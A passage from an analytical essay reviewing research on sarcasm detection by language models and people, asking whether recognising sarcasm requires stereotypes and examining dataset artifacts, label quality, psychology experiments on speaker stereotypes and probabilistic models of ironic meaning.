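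Gole and Miranskyy describe a similar mistake. Their model labelled the comment "Cause the whole system is rigged" sarcastic, but the gold label is "not sarcastic". They explain that the comment could pass for mockery of people who believe in rigged elections, although many Americans sincerely believed this in 2016. Nimase and Hong had suggested that a model may need a bias against conspiracy theorists, but that bias would have led to the wrong answer here.

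### Does the missing conversation explain the errors?

According to Abu Farha and colleagues, *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (Wallace et al., 2014) showed that annotators often need context to judge irony. Classifiers also tended to make mistakes on the texts for which annotators needed context.

People may not need much context to recognize sarcasm. Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024), in *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, took 24 situations from the sitcom *Friends*, changed the names, and used typed replies from 18 people who did not know the show well. In one scene, a newly divorced man cries in a bar that he wants to be married again, just before a woman in a wedding dress walks in. One reply was "There you go Ryan, a bride for you!"

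Other participants rated the 432 replies for sarcasm. They saw each reply alone, after a short context (the preceding dialogue, 26 words on average) or after a long context (a description of the scene, 66 words on average). Three people rated each version. By their average rating, 23% of the replies were sarcastic without context, 42% with the short context and 46% with the long one. The difference between the short and long contexts was not statistically significant.

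The experiment shows that context changes people's judgments, but not that it makes them more accurate, since the researchers did not ask the people who typed the replies what they meant. Raters also agreed less when they had more context. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call half the texts sarcastic at random, they will agree about half the time. If they agree 60% of the time, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. In the experiment, kappa was low in every condition, at 0.18 without context, 0.13 with the short context and 0.10 with the long context.

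Context helped the models in this study only slightly. On replies where all three raters agreed, BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, matched their judgement 55% of the time without context and 60% with either version of the context. The volunteers in Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues' study recognised 43% of the sarcastic comments without the preceding thread and 45% with it. Most had never heard of Reddit, so they may have found the thread as confusing as the comment.

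A much larger study appears to show a bigger benefit from context. Plepi, Buski and Flek (2023), in *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, collected about 35,000 tweets. They found the sarcastic ones by searching for messages such as "I was being sarcastic" and tracing the tweet each message referred to. They gathered the sincere ones at random. A classifier given only the tweet had an F1 of 74.4%, which rose to 84.9% when it was also given neighbouring tweets from the conversation.

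However, the neighbouring tweets include later replies from people who missed the sarcasm. Writers usually explain that they were being sarcastic because someone has misunderstood them, so this way of collecting data favours sarcastic tweets with such replies. The dataset includes a later reply for 13,420 of the 16,715 sarcastic tweets, but only 4,346 of the 18,535 sincere ones. A program that ignored the words and called a tweet sarcastic whenever the dataset included a later reply would be right about 13,420 sarcastic tweets and 14,189 sincere ones, an accuracy of 78%. The classifier that read only the tweet was 74.5% accurate. Much of the gain from conversation could therefore come simply from the presence of a reply.

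### Does it help to know the writer?

Neither the people nor the model in Abu Farha and colleagues' study recognised the sarcasm in "Biden is a great President like none other we have had". To recognise it, a reader has to know what the writer thinks of the president, as with Nashold's sentence about Reagan. The writer's past posts may show this without any assumption about a social group.

Plepi and colleagues tested this idea with 89 million past tweets by the authors in their collection. Their simplest successful method averaged the embeddings of each author's past tweets and gave the classifier that average along with the new tweet. This raised F1 from 74.4% to 80.1%. A network that also represented which users interact with each other reached 82.0%. When the classifier already had the conversation, information about the author added at most 0.7 points.

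Here too, the way the researchers collected the tweets may have inflated the gain. The sarcastic tweets came from conversations in which someone mentioned sarcasm, while the sincere tweets were a random sample. The classifier could partly be using an author's history to identify people who tend to get into arguments. Plepi and colleagues warn that models of this kind may label people rather than posts, which risks stereotyping.

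A second test by Abu Farha and colleagues gives clearer evidence that hard cases often lack the writer's real opinion. They showed annotators 200 sarcastic texts, each next to a sincere rewording by the same writer, and asked which was sarcastic. The majority vote was right 97% of the time, and the best model 87%. Guessing would score 50%, so the task is easier than judging a text alone. But the rewording also states what the writer actually thinks, and with that information the annotators' majority vote was rarely wrong.

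### Does common sense help?

Other sarcasm depends on what most people like and dislike. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude 3 took "i love doing laundry" literally, although the text was labeled sarcastic. A reader only has to know that laundry is a chore to suspect sarcasm. In Abu Farha and colleagues' study, people missed one of the 42 texts whose words clashed with the feeling the situation implied, while the model missed six.

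In *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?* (2021), Chowdhury and Chaturvedi added general beliefs and world knowledge to a sarcasm classifier, but it did not improve on the baseline. The paper appeared at a workshop for negative results. The result counts against this way of adding knowledge, but the knowledge itself could still matter. A language model may already have learned many everyday facts from its training texts, in which case adding them again would change little.

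A store of everyday facts would also lack many of the details that jokes rely on. In Gole and Miranskyy's data, someone responds to the news that Morgan Freeman has endorsed Hillary Clinton with "I'm officially an atheist now", and the model missed the sarcasm. The researchers think the reply alludes to Freeman's role as God in the film *Bruce Almighty*. Getting the joke would then require knowledge of one actor's career, and a stereotype about atheists or actors would not help.

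Gole and Miranskyy counted the names of people, places and organisations and found no statistically significant difference between the misclassified comments and the whole test set. The two also did not differ in length or in the number of posts in the thread. If obscure facts about people were the main obstacle, one might expect the misclassified comments to mention more names, but counting names is a crude test because a single unfamiliar name can make a model miss the sarcasm.

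Cultural knowledge mattered in the Arabic part of Abu Farha and colleagues' study. The best model missed 24 of the 200 sarcastic texts, while people missed 50, though the model also wrongly labelled more texts as sarcastic (249, compared with 101). Of the 21 sarcastic texts with dialect words, the model missed one and people missed eight. The researchers suggest that the model's training on a billion tweets had exposed it to dialects the annotators did not know. So a model can gain a lot from knowledge of a culture that includes no judgment of its people.

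### Hard cases with doubtful labels

Some texts would stay hard even for a model with all the relevant background knowledge, because their labels are questionable. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is by someone who is half Spanish, cannot speak Spanish and finds this "honestly so disappointing". The gold label is "sarcastic". GPT-4 classified the text as sincere, and the researchers suggest that it has difficulty detecting sarcasm about cultural identity. But the sentence reads like ordinary regret, and it is hard to find a sarcastic meaning in it. Claude 3 and Llama 3 both classified it as sarcastic, but Llama 3's answer is weak evidence for the gold label because it classified all seven examples that way.

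The human judgments that Yi and colleagues print show how common such doubts may be. The evaluator agreed with the gold label on two of the six misclassified posts, was unsure about another two, and sided with the model on the last two. One of these last two was a "villainous pro tip" about renaming someone's Bluetooth devices so that she does not forget you. Its gold label is "not ironic", but the evaluator thought the word "villainous" made it ironic. Six posts are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the researchers may have picked them because they were interesting.

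Plepi and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often one method of collecting labels goes wrong. An earlier version of their search for "being sarcastic" also caught expressions of doubt, such as "I can't tell if you are being sarcastic". They checked 500 of these messages by hand and found that 21 of the 45 tweets the earlier method had accepted as sarcastic were sincere or unclear. A model trained on those labels would have been taught that such tweets were sarcastic. With a stricter filter, 6 of the 115 accepted tweets were sincere or unclear.

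Disagreement between readers is harder to fix with a filter. Abu Farha and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Oprea and Magdy, which found that age, country and being a native speaker of English all affect how well people understand sarcasm. When researchers take a majority vote, the largest group among the annotators can decide the label, and a model that agrees with a smaller group is marked wrong. Knowing more about stereotypes would not settle such a case and would at best help the model predict which group's reading became the gold label.

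### Have larger models shrunk the problem?

Nimase and Hong left open whether larger language models would reduce the need for bias. Gole and Miranskyy found that larger models are better at detecting sarcasm in general. They trained models of different sizes on 13,668 political Reddit comments, each with its preceding thread, and tested them on another 3,406. Half of the test comments had a sarcasm tag from their author. The human scores come from the dataset's creators.

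| Classifier | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 73.8% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 75.5% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 78.1% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 83.5% |
| Average person | – | 83% |
| Majority vote of five people | – | 85% |

The largest GPT-3 model, over 400 times the size of the smallest, made about a quarter fewer errors than the smallest. Both Llama 2 models beat the largest GPT-3 model despite being smaller, though their scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of 108 training runs. The better Llama 2 model did about as well as an average person.

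It still got about 560 comments wrong. Some of these are probably untagged sarcasm, which the dataset's creators estimate at 2% of all comments. At that rate, about 34 of the 1,703 test comments labeled sincere would be sarcastic. A political forum may well have more. Oraby and colleagues estimate 12% for online debates, which would make the number about 200. Untagged sarcasm could therefore explain from almost none to over a third of the remaining errors.

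Unlike these models, the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 had no special training for the task, and they scored between 60% and 72% on the same comments. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 also flagged too many tweets as sarcastic. On tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, it found 89.5% of the sarcasm when given two worked examples, but only 37% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. It made about 14 false alarms for every miss.

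A model trained on one sarcasm dataset can do poorly on another. Yi and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on several datasets. Its scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 when the training and test texts came from the same debate forum, but from 0.35 to 0.60 when one set came from the forum and the other from Twitter. Models may partly learn the habits of one community, possibly including whom its members like to mock. Differences in length, style and labelling could also explain the gap.

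In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, on a harder task. The models had to classify lines of television dialogue as one of seven types of sarcasm or as not sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 had the best macro-F1, at 37%, while a trained person scored 67%. When told to reason step by step, Claude correctly classified 91% of the lines without sarcasm, but only 10% of the polite sarcasm and 6% of the passive-aggressive "brooding" sarcasm. Gao and colleagues suggest that these types depend on tone of voice and the relationship between speakers, which the written prompts did not convey.

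Advice about such models goes out of date quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's average F1 from 68.4% to 64.7%, and they argued that people grasp sarcasm intuitively rather than by logic. A year later, Gao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all five models they tested, compared with simply asking for an answer. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable. The strongest models of late 2026 are much stronger than any tested in these studies.

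Larger and better-trained models thus make fewer errors overall, at least on political Reddit comments. But a model could improve by several points overall and still misread remarks that depend on a stereotype, such as the joke about honest politicians. None of these studies scores such remarks separately, so it is unknown whether models have got better at them.

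## Do people use stereotypes to recognise sarcasm?

The best evidence for Nimase and Hong's claim comes from psychology experiments, not from classifier errors. In several of these, people found the same remark more sarcastic when it came from someone like a comedian than from someone like a priest.

A remark can involve a stereotype about the speaker, the target or both. If a comedian says "What a smart professor", the belief that comedians joke a lot may help a listener guess whether the remark is a joke, and the belief that professors are clever may help explain what the joke is about. Most of the experiments test beliefs about speakers, while Nimase and Hong's examples mostly concern the people and ideas discussed in a text, such as pro-lifers or intelligent design.

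### The speaker's job and gender

*Memory-based and on-line processing of metaphoric sarcasm* (Katz, 2002) describes an experiment that Katz and Pexman published in 1997. They first asked people how members of different occupations talk. People expected clergymen, doctors and teachers to use metaphor more than irony, and comedians, police officers and factory workers to use irony more than metaphor.

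Katz and Pexman then wrote short stories in which a character makes a remark such as "Children are precious gems". This can be a sincere metaphor or a sarcastic comment on children who are behaving badly. Some stories favoured the sincere reading, some favoured the sarcastic one, and others were neutral. The speaker had a job from one of the two groups, except in some neutral stories that mentioned no job. Each participant read a given remark in only one version, but across the experiment speakers from both groups made every remark, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

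After each story, participants rated how sarcastic and how mocking the speaker was. The story affected the ratings, but neutral stories produced the same ratings as sincere ones, so readers seem to have taken the metaphors as sincere by default. Speakers with "ironic" jobs seemed more sarcastic, at least when the metaphor was familiar. This effect was more general when the rating question mentioned the job, which suggests that it depends partly on drawing attention to the job. Participants also had better memory for remarks by speakers with ironic jobs, a sign that they had taken in the job while reading.

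Pexman and Olineck (2002), in *Understanding irony*, extended this research to remarks that aren't metaphors. Champagne-Lavau and Charest (2015), in *Theory of Mind and Context Processing in Schizophrenia*, quote their explanation that certain jobs suggest a critical person who expresses criticism indirectly, through humour and insincerity. On this account, the listener uses the job to estimate the speaker's attitude and style, even if the remark doesn't mention any group.

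Gender has a similar effect. *Saying What You Don't Mean*, a review by Katz, Blasko and Kazmerski (2004), reports that people rate the same comment as more sarcastic when a man makes it than when a woman does. It also reports that men make sarcastic remarks almost twice as often as women, so the stereotype may partly reflect a real difference. In *When Sugar-Coated Words Taste Dry* (Milanowicz, Tarnowski and Bokus, 2017), men and women responded to ironic remarks in their own words, and the men's responses were more ironic in every condition. But an average difference is little help in judging any one remark. If men were sarcastic in 10% of their remarks and women in 5%, the best guess about a remark by either would still be that it was sincere.

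### When do readers use the stereotype?

People give ratings after they finish reading, so ratings don't show whether the stereotype affected the reading itself. In a follow-up from 2000, which Katz also describes, people read similar stories one word at a time, at their own pace, while a computer timed each word. In neutral stories, they spent longer on the last word of the remark if the story had mentioned the speaker's job, so they had registered the job by then, before anyone asked them about sarcasm. However, the effect on reading time was strongest for unfamiliar metaphors, while the effect on ratings was clearest for familiar ones.

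It is less clear whether a fitting stereotype speeds up the recognition of sarcasm. Katz and colleagues report that readers read a remark faster in a sarcastic story if the speaker had an "ironic" job, and then started the next sentence without delay. They report a delay when such a speaker appeared in a sincere story. Katz's earlier account of the 2000 experiment gives nearly the opposite pattern. After remarks by these speakers, readers moved on to the next sentence over 100 milliseconds more slowly in sarcastic stories than in sincere ones. The two accounts may refer to different words or analyses. Both support the idea that readers consider the speaker's job early, but it remains unclear whether this saves them time.

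The review also mentions early results in which readers read the last words of a sarcastic remark more slowly when the speaker was a woman, especially if she was talking to another woman. Katz and colleagues suggest that readers need extra time to reconcile the remark with their stereotypes.

### Weighing several clues at once

Katz and colleagues explain these results with a constraint-satisfaction model. On this view, a reader does not first work out the literal meaning and look for another only if it fails. Instead, the process runs as follows:

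1. The reader considers the sincere and sarcastic readings at the same time.
2. Each clue, such as the story, the speaker's job or the familiarity of the phrase, immediately adds support to one reading or the other.
3. If the clues agree, one reading wins quickly. If they are evenly balanced, the competition lasts longer and reading slows down.

One timing result fits the third step well. Readers spent over 100 milliseconds longer on the last word of a remark in neutral stories than in stories that favoured either reading.

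Katz and colleagues give no formula, but the logistic function that classifiers use can illustrate the idea. Suppose a remark starts with a score of −1 because people assume sincerity by default. A clear clash with the story adds 3, and a blatant clash adds 6. A comedian as the speaker adds 0.5, and a priest subtracts 0.5. These invented numbers give the following probabilities of a sarcastic reading.

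| Story | Priest | Unknown speaker | Comedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18% | 27% | 38% |
| Clear clash | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Blatant clash | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The job has the same weight in every row, but it changes the probability by 20 percentage points in the neutral story and by less than one point when the clash is blatant. The job would change the answer only if the other clues were almost balanced. At a score of 0, for example, the comedian's remark would have a 62% chance of being sarcastic and the priest's 38%.

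Other models can also explain much of the evidence. The psychologist Rachel Giora argues that readers always process the most familiar meaning of a phrase promptly, even when the context favours another. In the 2000 experiment, readers took 54 milliseconds longer to start the next sentence after a sarcastic story than after a sincere one, which may mean that sarcasm takes longer to recognise than metaphor. Katz accepts that the results are compatible with Giora's view.

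### What the listener expects of the target

Stereotypes about the target affect when people choose to be ironic. Burgers and Beukeboom (2016), in *Stereotype transmission and maintenance through interpersonal communication*, call this the "irony bias". In two experiments, participants found irony more appropriate for behaviour that breaks a stereotype than for behaviour that fits one. In a third, participants used irony more often for behaviour that breaks a stereotype.

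This helps explain why "What a smart professor" works well after a professor's dim comment. A listener could understand the remark in these steps:

1. The comment was dim, so "smart" can't be a sincere description of it.
2. The speaker is therefore probably criticising the professor.
3. People expect professors to be clever, so this one has fallen short of expectations.
4. That explains why the speaker said "professor" and not just "person".

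Only the last two steps require the stereotype, and the listener has already recognised the sarcasm by then. Suppose a boxer makes the same comment, and the listener knows the cliché that boxers are not very bright. The irony bias implies that "What a smart boxer" is a less fitting remark because the boxer's comment matches the cliché, but the listener would still easily recognise the remark as sarcasm.

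Listeners can often rely on a more general expectation instead of a stereotype. Puhacheuskaya and Järvikivi (2021), in *I was being sarcastic!*, point out that "You are indeed a great chef!" works as sarcasm after a bad meal without any reminder of what people had hoped for. Everyone wants a meal to be good, whatever they believe about chefs. Similarly, people generally hope a comment will be sensible, whoever makes it.

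Ironic praise, which uses negative words to convey a positive meaning, is harder to understand without a specific expectation. "You are indeed a terrible chef!" makes more sense after a delicious meal if the cook had predicted a disaster. A negative stereotype could supply the missing expectation. If an elderly driver parks perfectly in a tiny space and a passenger says "Old people just can't park", a listener who knows the stereotype will understand what the passenger is mocking.

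Stereotypes about the target probably matter most when the text describes no event. The joke about honest politicians, for example, mentions no dishonest act that would contradict the praise. Burgers and Beukeboom's three experiments don't show how often readers rely on stereotypes this way, because they tested when people find irony fitting and when they use it, not how readers recognise it.

### Do stereotypes help people get the right answer?

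Katz and Pexman's ratings don't measure whether readers understood the speaker correctly, because a remark can seem more sarcastic without being so. Some later experiments do measure this. Zalla, Amsellem and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders Do Not Use Social Stereotypes*, tested 17 autistic adults and 17 non-autistic adults in France. In one story, Marie-Ève boasts that she can memorise a 20-line poem in five minutes, then forgets half of it. An actor later remarks that she has "a phenomenal memory". Participants had to choose whether the actor meant that her memory was good or that it wasn't.

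The non-autistic participants understood more of the ironic remarks when the speaker had an "ironic" job, such as actor or plumber, than when the speaker had a job such as librarian or vet. The speaker's job made no significant difference to how many the autistic participants understood, even though they knew the stereotypes. When the researchers asked them directly how likely people in each job were to be sarcastic, their answers were similar to other people's.

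The autistic participants still recognised much of the irony. Across ironic and sincere remarks, they answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even so, it suggests that a person can know a stereotype, make little use of it and still understand many ironic remarks.

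Champagne-Lavau and Charest ran a larger experiment in Montreal, with 30 people with schizophrenia and 30 without. Participants read 48 stories and explained in their own words what the speaker meant. Both groups understood ironic remarks better when the speaker had an "ironic" job.

These two experiments could detect whether expecting sarcasm from an actor helps readers recognise it, but they had little chance of detecting whether it also leads readers to mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm. Their sincere remarks were blunt criticisms, such as "Marie has a poor memory" after Marie had forgotten something. Few readers would take that as sarcasm, whoever said it. A better test would include an actor who sincerely praises someone's excellent memory.

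Zalla and colleagues also don't mention swapping the jobs between stories, as Katz and Pexman did. In the actor's story, a boast clashes strongly with a failure. In the vet's story, the vet tells a colleague who seems a little more tired than usual that she looks well. If the other stories differed in the same way, some of the benefit could come from clearer irony. But the autistic participants read the same stories without a significant benefit, which counts against this explanation.

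Kieckhäfer, Felsenheimer and Rapp (2019), in *A New Test for Irony Detection*, did include sincere praise, and found that the speaker's job made no significant difference to accuracy. Their 96 healthy German-speaking participants watched a video that introduced either an actor or a doctor, then read text messages from that person and classified each as ironic or literal. They averaged 36.3 correct answers out of 40.

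This result doesn't rule out an effect when irony is harder to recognise. The researchers had selected messages that people in an earlier test found clearly ironic or clearly literal, so the sender's job could make little difference to participants' answers. They also compared total scores. If participants were more likely to call an actor's messages ironic, they would have gained points on the ironic messages and lost them on the literal ones, so the total could have stayed the same.

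### When the speaker has a foreign accent

Beliefs about a speaker can also make people less likely to recognise irony. Puhacheuskaya and Järvikivi recorded English conversations between native speakers from Canada and native speakers of Mandarin, with each remark in both accents. The 93 native English speakers in the final sample rated how ironic the remarks were, from 1 to 7.

| Type of remark | Canadian accent | Mandarin accent |
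|---|---|---|
| Ironic criticism | 6.14 | 5.64 |
| Ironic praise | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Literal criticism | 2.84 | 2.87 |
| Literal praise | 2.20 | 2.17 |

The foreign accent lowered the ratings only for ironic remarks. Listeners may have suspected the speaker had picked the wrong word or misunderstood what happened. They were also less certain they had understood ironic criticism in a foreign accent.

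Unclear pronunciation is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers tested how well people understood the key words and this did not predict the irony ratings. The dissertation *Language comprehension under uncertainty* (Puhacheuskaya, 2025) adds that *The impact of foreign accent on irony and its consequences* (Bazzi, Brouwer and Foucart, 2022) found similar results without using speech.

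There was also no sign that hostility to immigrants caused the effect. Right-leaning listeners were worse at telling ironic remarks from literal ones, but the gap was no larger for foreign speakers than for native ones. A belief about how well foreigners speak a language can affect a listener's judgment even if the listener isn't hostile to foreigners.

An earlier experiment found a smaller effect. Caffarra, Michell and Martin (2018), in *The impact of foreign accent on irony interpretation*, played stories in Spanish to 41 native speakers. A British accent lowered ratings of ironic praise by 0.14 points on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to ratings of ironic criticism. The participants believed that people in English-speaking countries use less irony than people in Spain. Caffarra and colleagues mention this stereotype as one possible explanation, along with doubts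 about how skilfully foreigners use the language.

### Does a classifier need the same clues?

The occupation experiments make it likely that people sometimes use stereotypes to interpret ambiguous remarks, but a classifier doesn't necessarily have to, because other clues can often replace them. For example, Kreuz and Link (2002), in *Asymmetries in the use of verbal irony*, found that people read ironic statements faster, and rated them as more ironic, when the speaker and listener shared more knowledge. This effect is similar to the one Katz and colleagues report for comedians, but it depends on shared knowledge rather than a belief about a group.

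Knowing the individual speaker can help in the same way. Caffarra and colleagues cite a study in which listeners' brains responded differently to the same ironic statements depending on whether the speaker often used irony. A classifier could use a writer's earlier posts to estimate how often they use irony.

People may also have reasons for using stereotypes that software doesn't have. Zalla and colleagues describe stereotypes as "energy-saving devices" that guide expectations automatically. A listener in conversation has to respond within moments and may know only the speaker's job title, whereas a classifier can process a long thread before it answers. The classifier may still learn shortcuts if they improve its training score, but those would come from the training data and scoring method, which developers can change.

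The experiments on speakers have little bearing on Nimase and Hong's own classifiers, which received only the text of a post or tweet, with no indication of whether the writer was a comedian or a priest. A model might infer something about the writer from the wording, but that would be a different process from the experiments, where the story states the speaker's job.

How much a speaker stereotype would help a model also depends on the gold labels. If annotators know who wrote a text and find men's remarks more sarcastic, a model that does the same will match their labels better. If the labels record what the writers meant, the stereotype helps only to the extent that it is accurate. A model that had learned to copy the listeners' ratings of the ironic remarks in Mandarin-accented English would have moved further from what the speakers meant.

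## Must a model endorse a stereotype to recognise it in a sarcastic remark?

A model probably doesn't have to endorse a stereotype to recognise it in a sarcastic remark, but a small classifier may have no way to keep other people's beliefs apart from facts. Nimase and Hong don't set out their reasoning step by step. To conclude that a classifier needs society's biases, they seem to need three premises:

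1. Some remarks are recognisable as sarcasm only to someone who has a certain stereotype in mind.
2. A classifier that labels these remarks correctly must therefore represent the stereotype.
3. To represent a stereotype is to be biased.

The last premise is the weakest, because it doesn't distinguish between knowing, endorsing and relying on a stereotype. One stereotype is that politicians are liars. A model knows this stereotype if it represents the fact that many people believe it. It endorses the stereotype if it treats the belief as true, for example by answering "yes" when a user asks whether politicians are liars. It relies on the stereotype if it lets someone's group membership change a decision about them, for example by flagging an expense claim as suspicious because the claimant is a politician. Knowing a stereotype doesn't logically require endorsing it or relying on it.

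### When does sarcasm depend on a stereotype?

Many sarcastic remarks about members of a group don't depend on a stereotype, and the echoic theory of irony explains why. According to this theory, an ironic speaker echoes a thought she attributes to someone else or to people in general, and shows that she rejects it. Sperber and Wilson (1998) defend the theory against several critics in *Irony and relevance*. The echo can be loose. If a habitually late friend promises to be ready by five, "Sure, you'll be ready at five" echoes his words, while "You're so punctual!" echoes only the general norm that people should be on time.

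Speakers can always echo such norms, so a bad meal is enough to make "You are indeed a great chef!" sarcastic. Echoing an expectation that goes against the norms works only if the listener can attribute it to someone. In Sperber and Wilson's example, John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary remarks, "John was certainly knocked out early." The irony depends on whether one of her listeners had expected or hoped that John would lose in the first round.

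Premise 1 is therefore true of some remarks, such as the joke about honest politicians or ironic praise that echoes a stereotype, but usually not of sarcastic criticism of a particular failure.

Premise 2 holds for some of the remaining cases. Suppose a classifier receives only the sentence "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart" and the same sentence about nurses. The gold label is "sarcastic" for politicians and "not sarcastic" for nurses. The sentences differ in one word, so a classifier that gets both right must have learned something about politicians or nurses. If it also had the writer's earlier posts, it might not need to rely on either group's general reputation.

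### Whose belief does the speaker have in mind?

According to Yus (2016), a hearer who follows the echoic theory's path to an ironic meaning has to recognise that the remark is an echo, identify whose opinion it echoes, and recognise that the speaker rejects that opinion. Imagine that a team has spent all morning looking for a software bug. Priya finds it in five minutes, and her colleague Tom says, "As we all know, women can't code." A listener could understand him as follows:

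1. Tom's words repeat a familiar claim just after an event that counts against it, so he is probably echoing the claim.
2. The people who make this claim are those who think women are worse programmers than men.
3. Tom has just watched Priya succeed where the others failed, so he is probably mocking those people.

To recognise the sarcasm, a listener has to know that some people believe women can't code, but doesn't have to believe it too. Sharing the belief could even make the sarcasm harder to recognise, because the listener might put Priya's success down to luck and think Tom's remark was sincere.

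The pretense theory, the main rival to the echoic theory, has the same implication. Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argue that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to recognise the pretense. On this account, Tom pretends to be a sexist talking to people who would agree with him. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some researchers consider the two theories indistinguishable and others have combined them. On either theory, the listener attributes the stereotype to someone and can reject it.

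It may be harder to tell what Tom believes. He could be mocking sexists, or he could mean that Priya is a surprising exception. The second reading is plausible because people prefer irony when describing behaviour that breaks a stereotype, and they may hold that stereotype themselves. A hate-speech filter would have to distinguish these readings, but a sarcasm classifier can label the remark correctly without doing so, because Tom doesn't mean his words literally in either case.

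### The speaker's opinion as a probability

A simple calculation shows where a stereotype can help a classifier. Suppose someone praises a politician's honesty. Let d be the chance that the speaker disapproves of politicians, i the chance that a disapprover would say these words ironically, and a the chance that an approver would say them sincerely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

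P(sarcastic | praise) = d·i / (d·i + (1 − d)·a)

The formula assumes that disapprovers never flatter and approvers never joke. With the invented values i = 0.2 and a = 0.5, it gives these results for 1,000 potential speakers:

| Chance of disapproval (d) | Disapprovers who say the words | Approvers who say the words | P(sarcastic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 450 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 250 | 0.29 |
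| 0.9 | 180 | 50 | 0.78 |

The same words are almost certainly sincere in the first row and probably sarcastic in the last. The two readings are equally likely when d = a / (a + i), which is about 0.71 here. So even if 60% of people disapprove of politicians, the praise is more likely to be sincere, because approvers say such things more readily. A model therefore needs to know roughly how common the negative opinion is, not just that it exists.

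The formula has no term for the classifier's own opinion of politicians. A widespread stereotype is evidence about d, and a model should revise its estimate of d if the writer's other posts show a different view. A model that treated the stereotype as an obvious truth that every speaker accepts would set d to 1 and label every sincere compliment to a politician as sarcastic.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) propose a more general model of the same kind in *(RSA)²*. It extends the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models in which a listener infers what a speaker means by considering why the speaker would choose those words. The basic version rules out any meaning that conflicts with the literal words. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, its listener must conclude that the speaker is enjoying the weather.

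The newer model adds a hidden variable r for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. The listener finds the probability of each meaning m under each strategy, then averages over the strategies according to how likely each is, given the context c and the words u:

P(m | c, u) = Σᵣ P(m | c, u, r) · P(r | c, u)

Suppose that, given the blizzard, irony has a probability of 0.8, and hyperbole and literal speech have 0.1 each. If the ironic meaning is "terrible", the hyperbolic meaning is "good" and the literal meaning is "amazing", the listener gives "terrible" a probability of 0.8.

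The simple formula calculates the chance of sarcasm from the speaker's likely opinion, while (RSA)² takes the chance of each strategy as an input and calculates the intended meaning. A stereotype could affect that input or the model's starting estimate of what speakers are likely to mean in a given context. In either case, it would serve as evidence about the speaker.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also show that a language model can fail when no stereotype is involved. In one test item, a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a new pupil who did poorly in her entrance exam. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, gave a 99% probability to the meaning that the pupil is smart and 0.2% to the meaning that she is not very clever. The prompt included the exam result, so the model had the information it needed but didn't use it properly.

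### Can people recognise a prejudice without adopting it?

Experiments by Beukeboom and Burgers suggest that they can. In the first, 177 Dutch participants imagined starting a job at a company where another team was known as the "Ruysdaelers". They read eight anecdotes in which their new colleagues discussed members of that team. Four described friendly behaviour, such as helping a slow co-worker, and four unfriendly behaviour. The group was fictional, so participants had no existing stereotype of it.

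Each anecdote ended with a colleague's comment. One group of participants read only literal comments. A second group read ironic comments on the friendly behaviour, such as "Gee, that is a mean Ruysdaeler" about someone who had helped, and literal comments on the rest. A third group read ironic comments only on the unfriendly behaviour. Participants then rated their own impression of the Ruysdaelers and the impression they thought their colleagues had.

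The second experiment used a recorded lunch conversation about the competence of another fictional group, the "Brinkers". The table gives average ratings from both experiments, on scales from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive).

| Rating | All comments literal | Ironic about good behaviour | Ironic about bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: colleagues' attitude | 3.59 | 1.81 | 3.57 |
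| Experiment 1: participants' own attitude | 4.09 | 4.63 | 3.81 |
| Experiment 2: colleagues' view of competence | 4.29 | 2.78 | 4.55 |
| Experiment 2: participants' own view of competence | 4.62 | 4.70 | 4.63 |

Participants who read ironic insults about friendly behaviour inferred that their colleagues were prejudiced against the Ruysdaelers. They also thought their colleagues saw the group as less competent, though the comments were only about friendliness. Yet the participants themselves rated the group more favourably than those who read literal comments did. Beukeboom and Burgers suggest that the participants were reacting against a prejudice they had noticed.

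That favourable reaction did not recur in the second experiment, where participants' own ratings hardly differed between conditions. The sample was smaller. Of the 189 people who started, 98 remained, partly because some could not hear the recording. But participants again inferred the speakers' prejudice without showing any sign of adopting it.

Participants learned little about their colleagues' views from irony about bad behaviour. This fits the echoic theory. "That is a nice Ruysdaeler", said of someone unfriendly, echoes the norm that people should be nice and doesn't imply that anyone expected anything special of Ruysdaelers. "That is a mean Ruysdaeler", said of someone helpful, makes sense only if somebody expected the group to be mean.

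The experiments also show an exception to premise 2, since a hearer who doesn't already know a stereotype can work it out from the pattern of a speaker's remarks. However, the participants had the full story behind each comment, which a classifier given a single post usually lacks.

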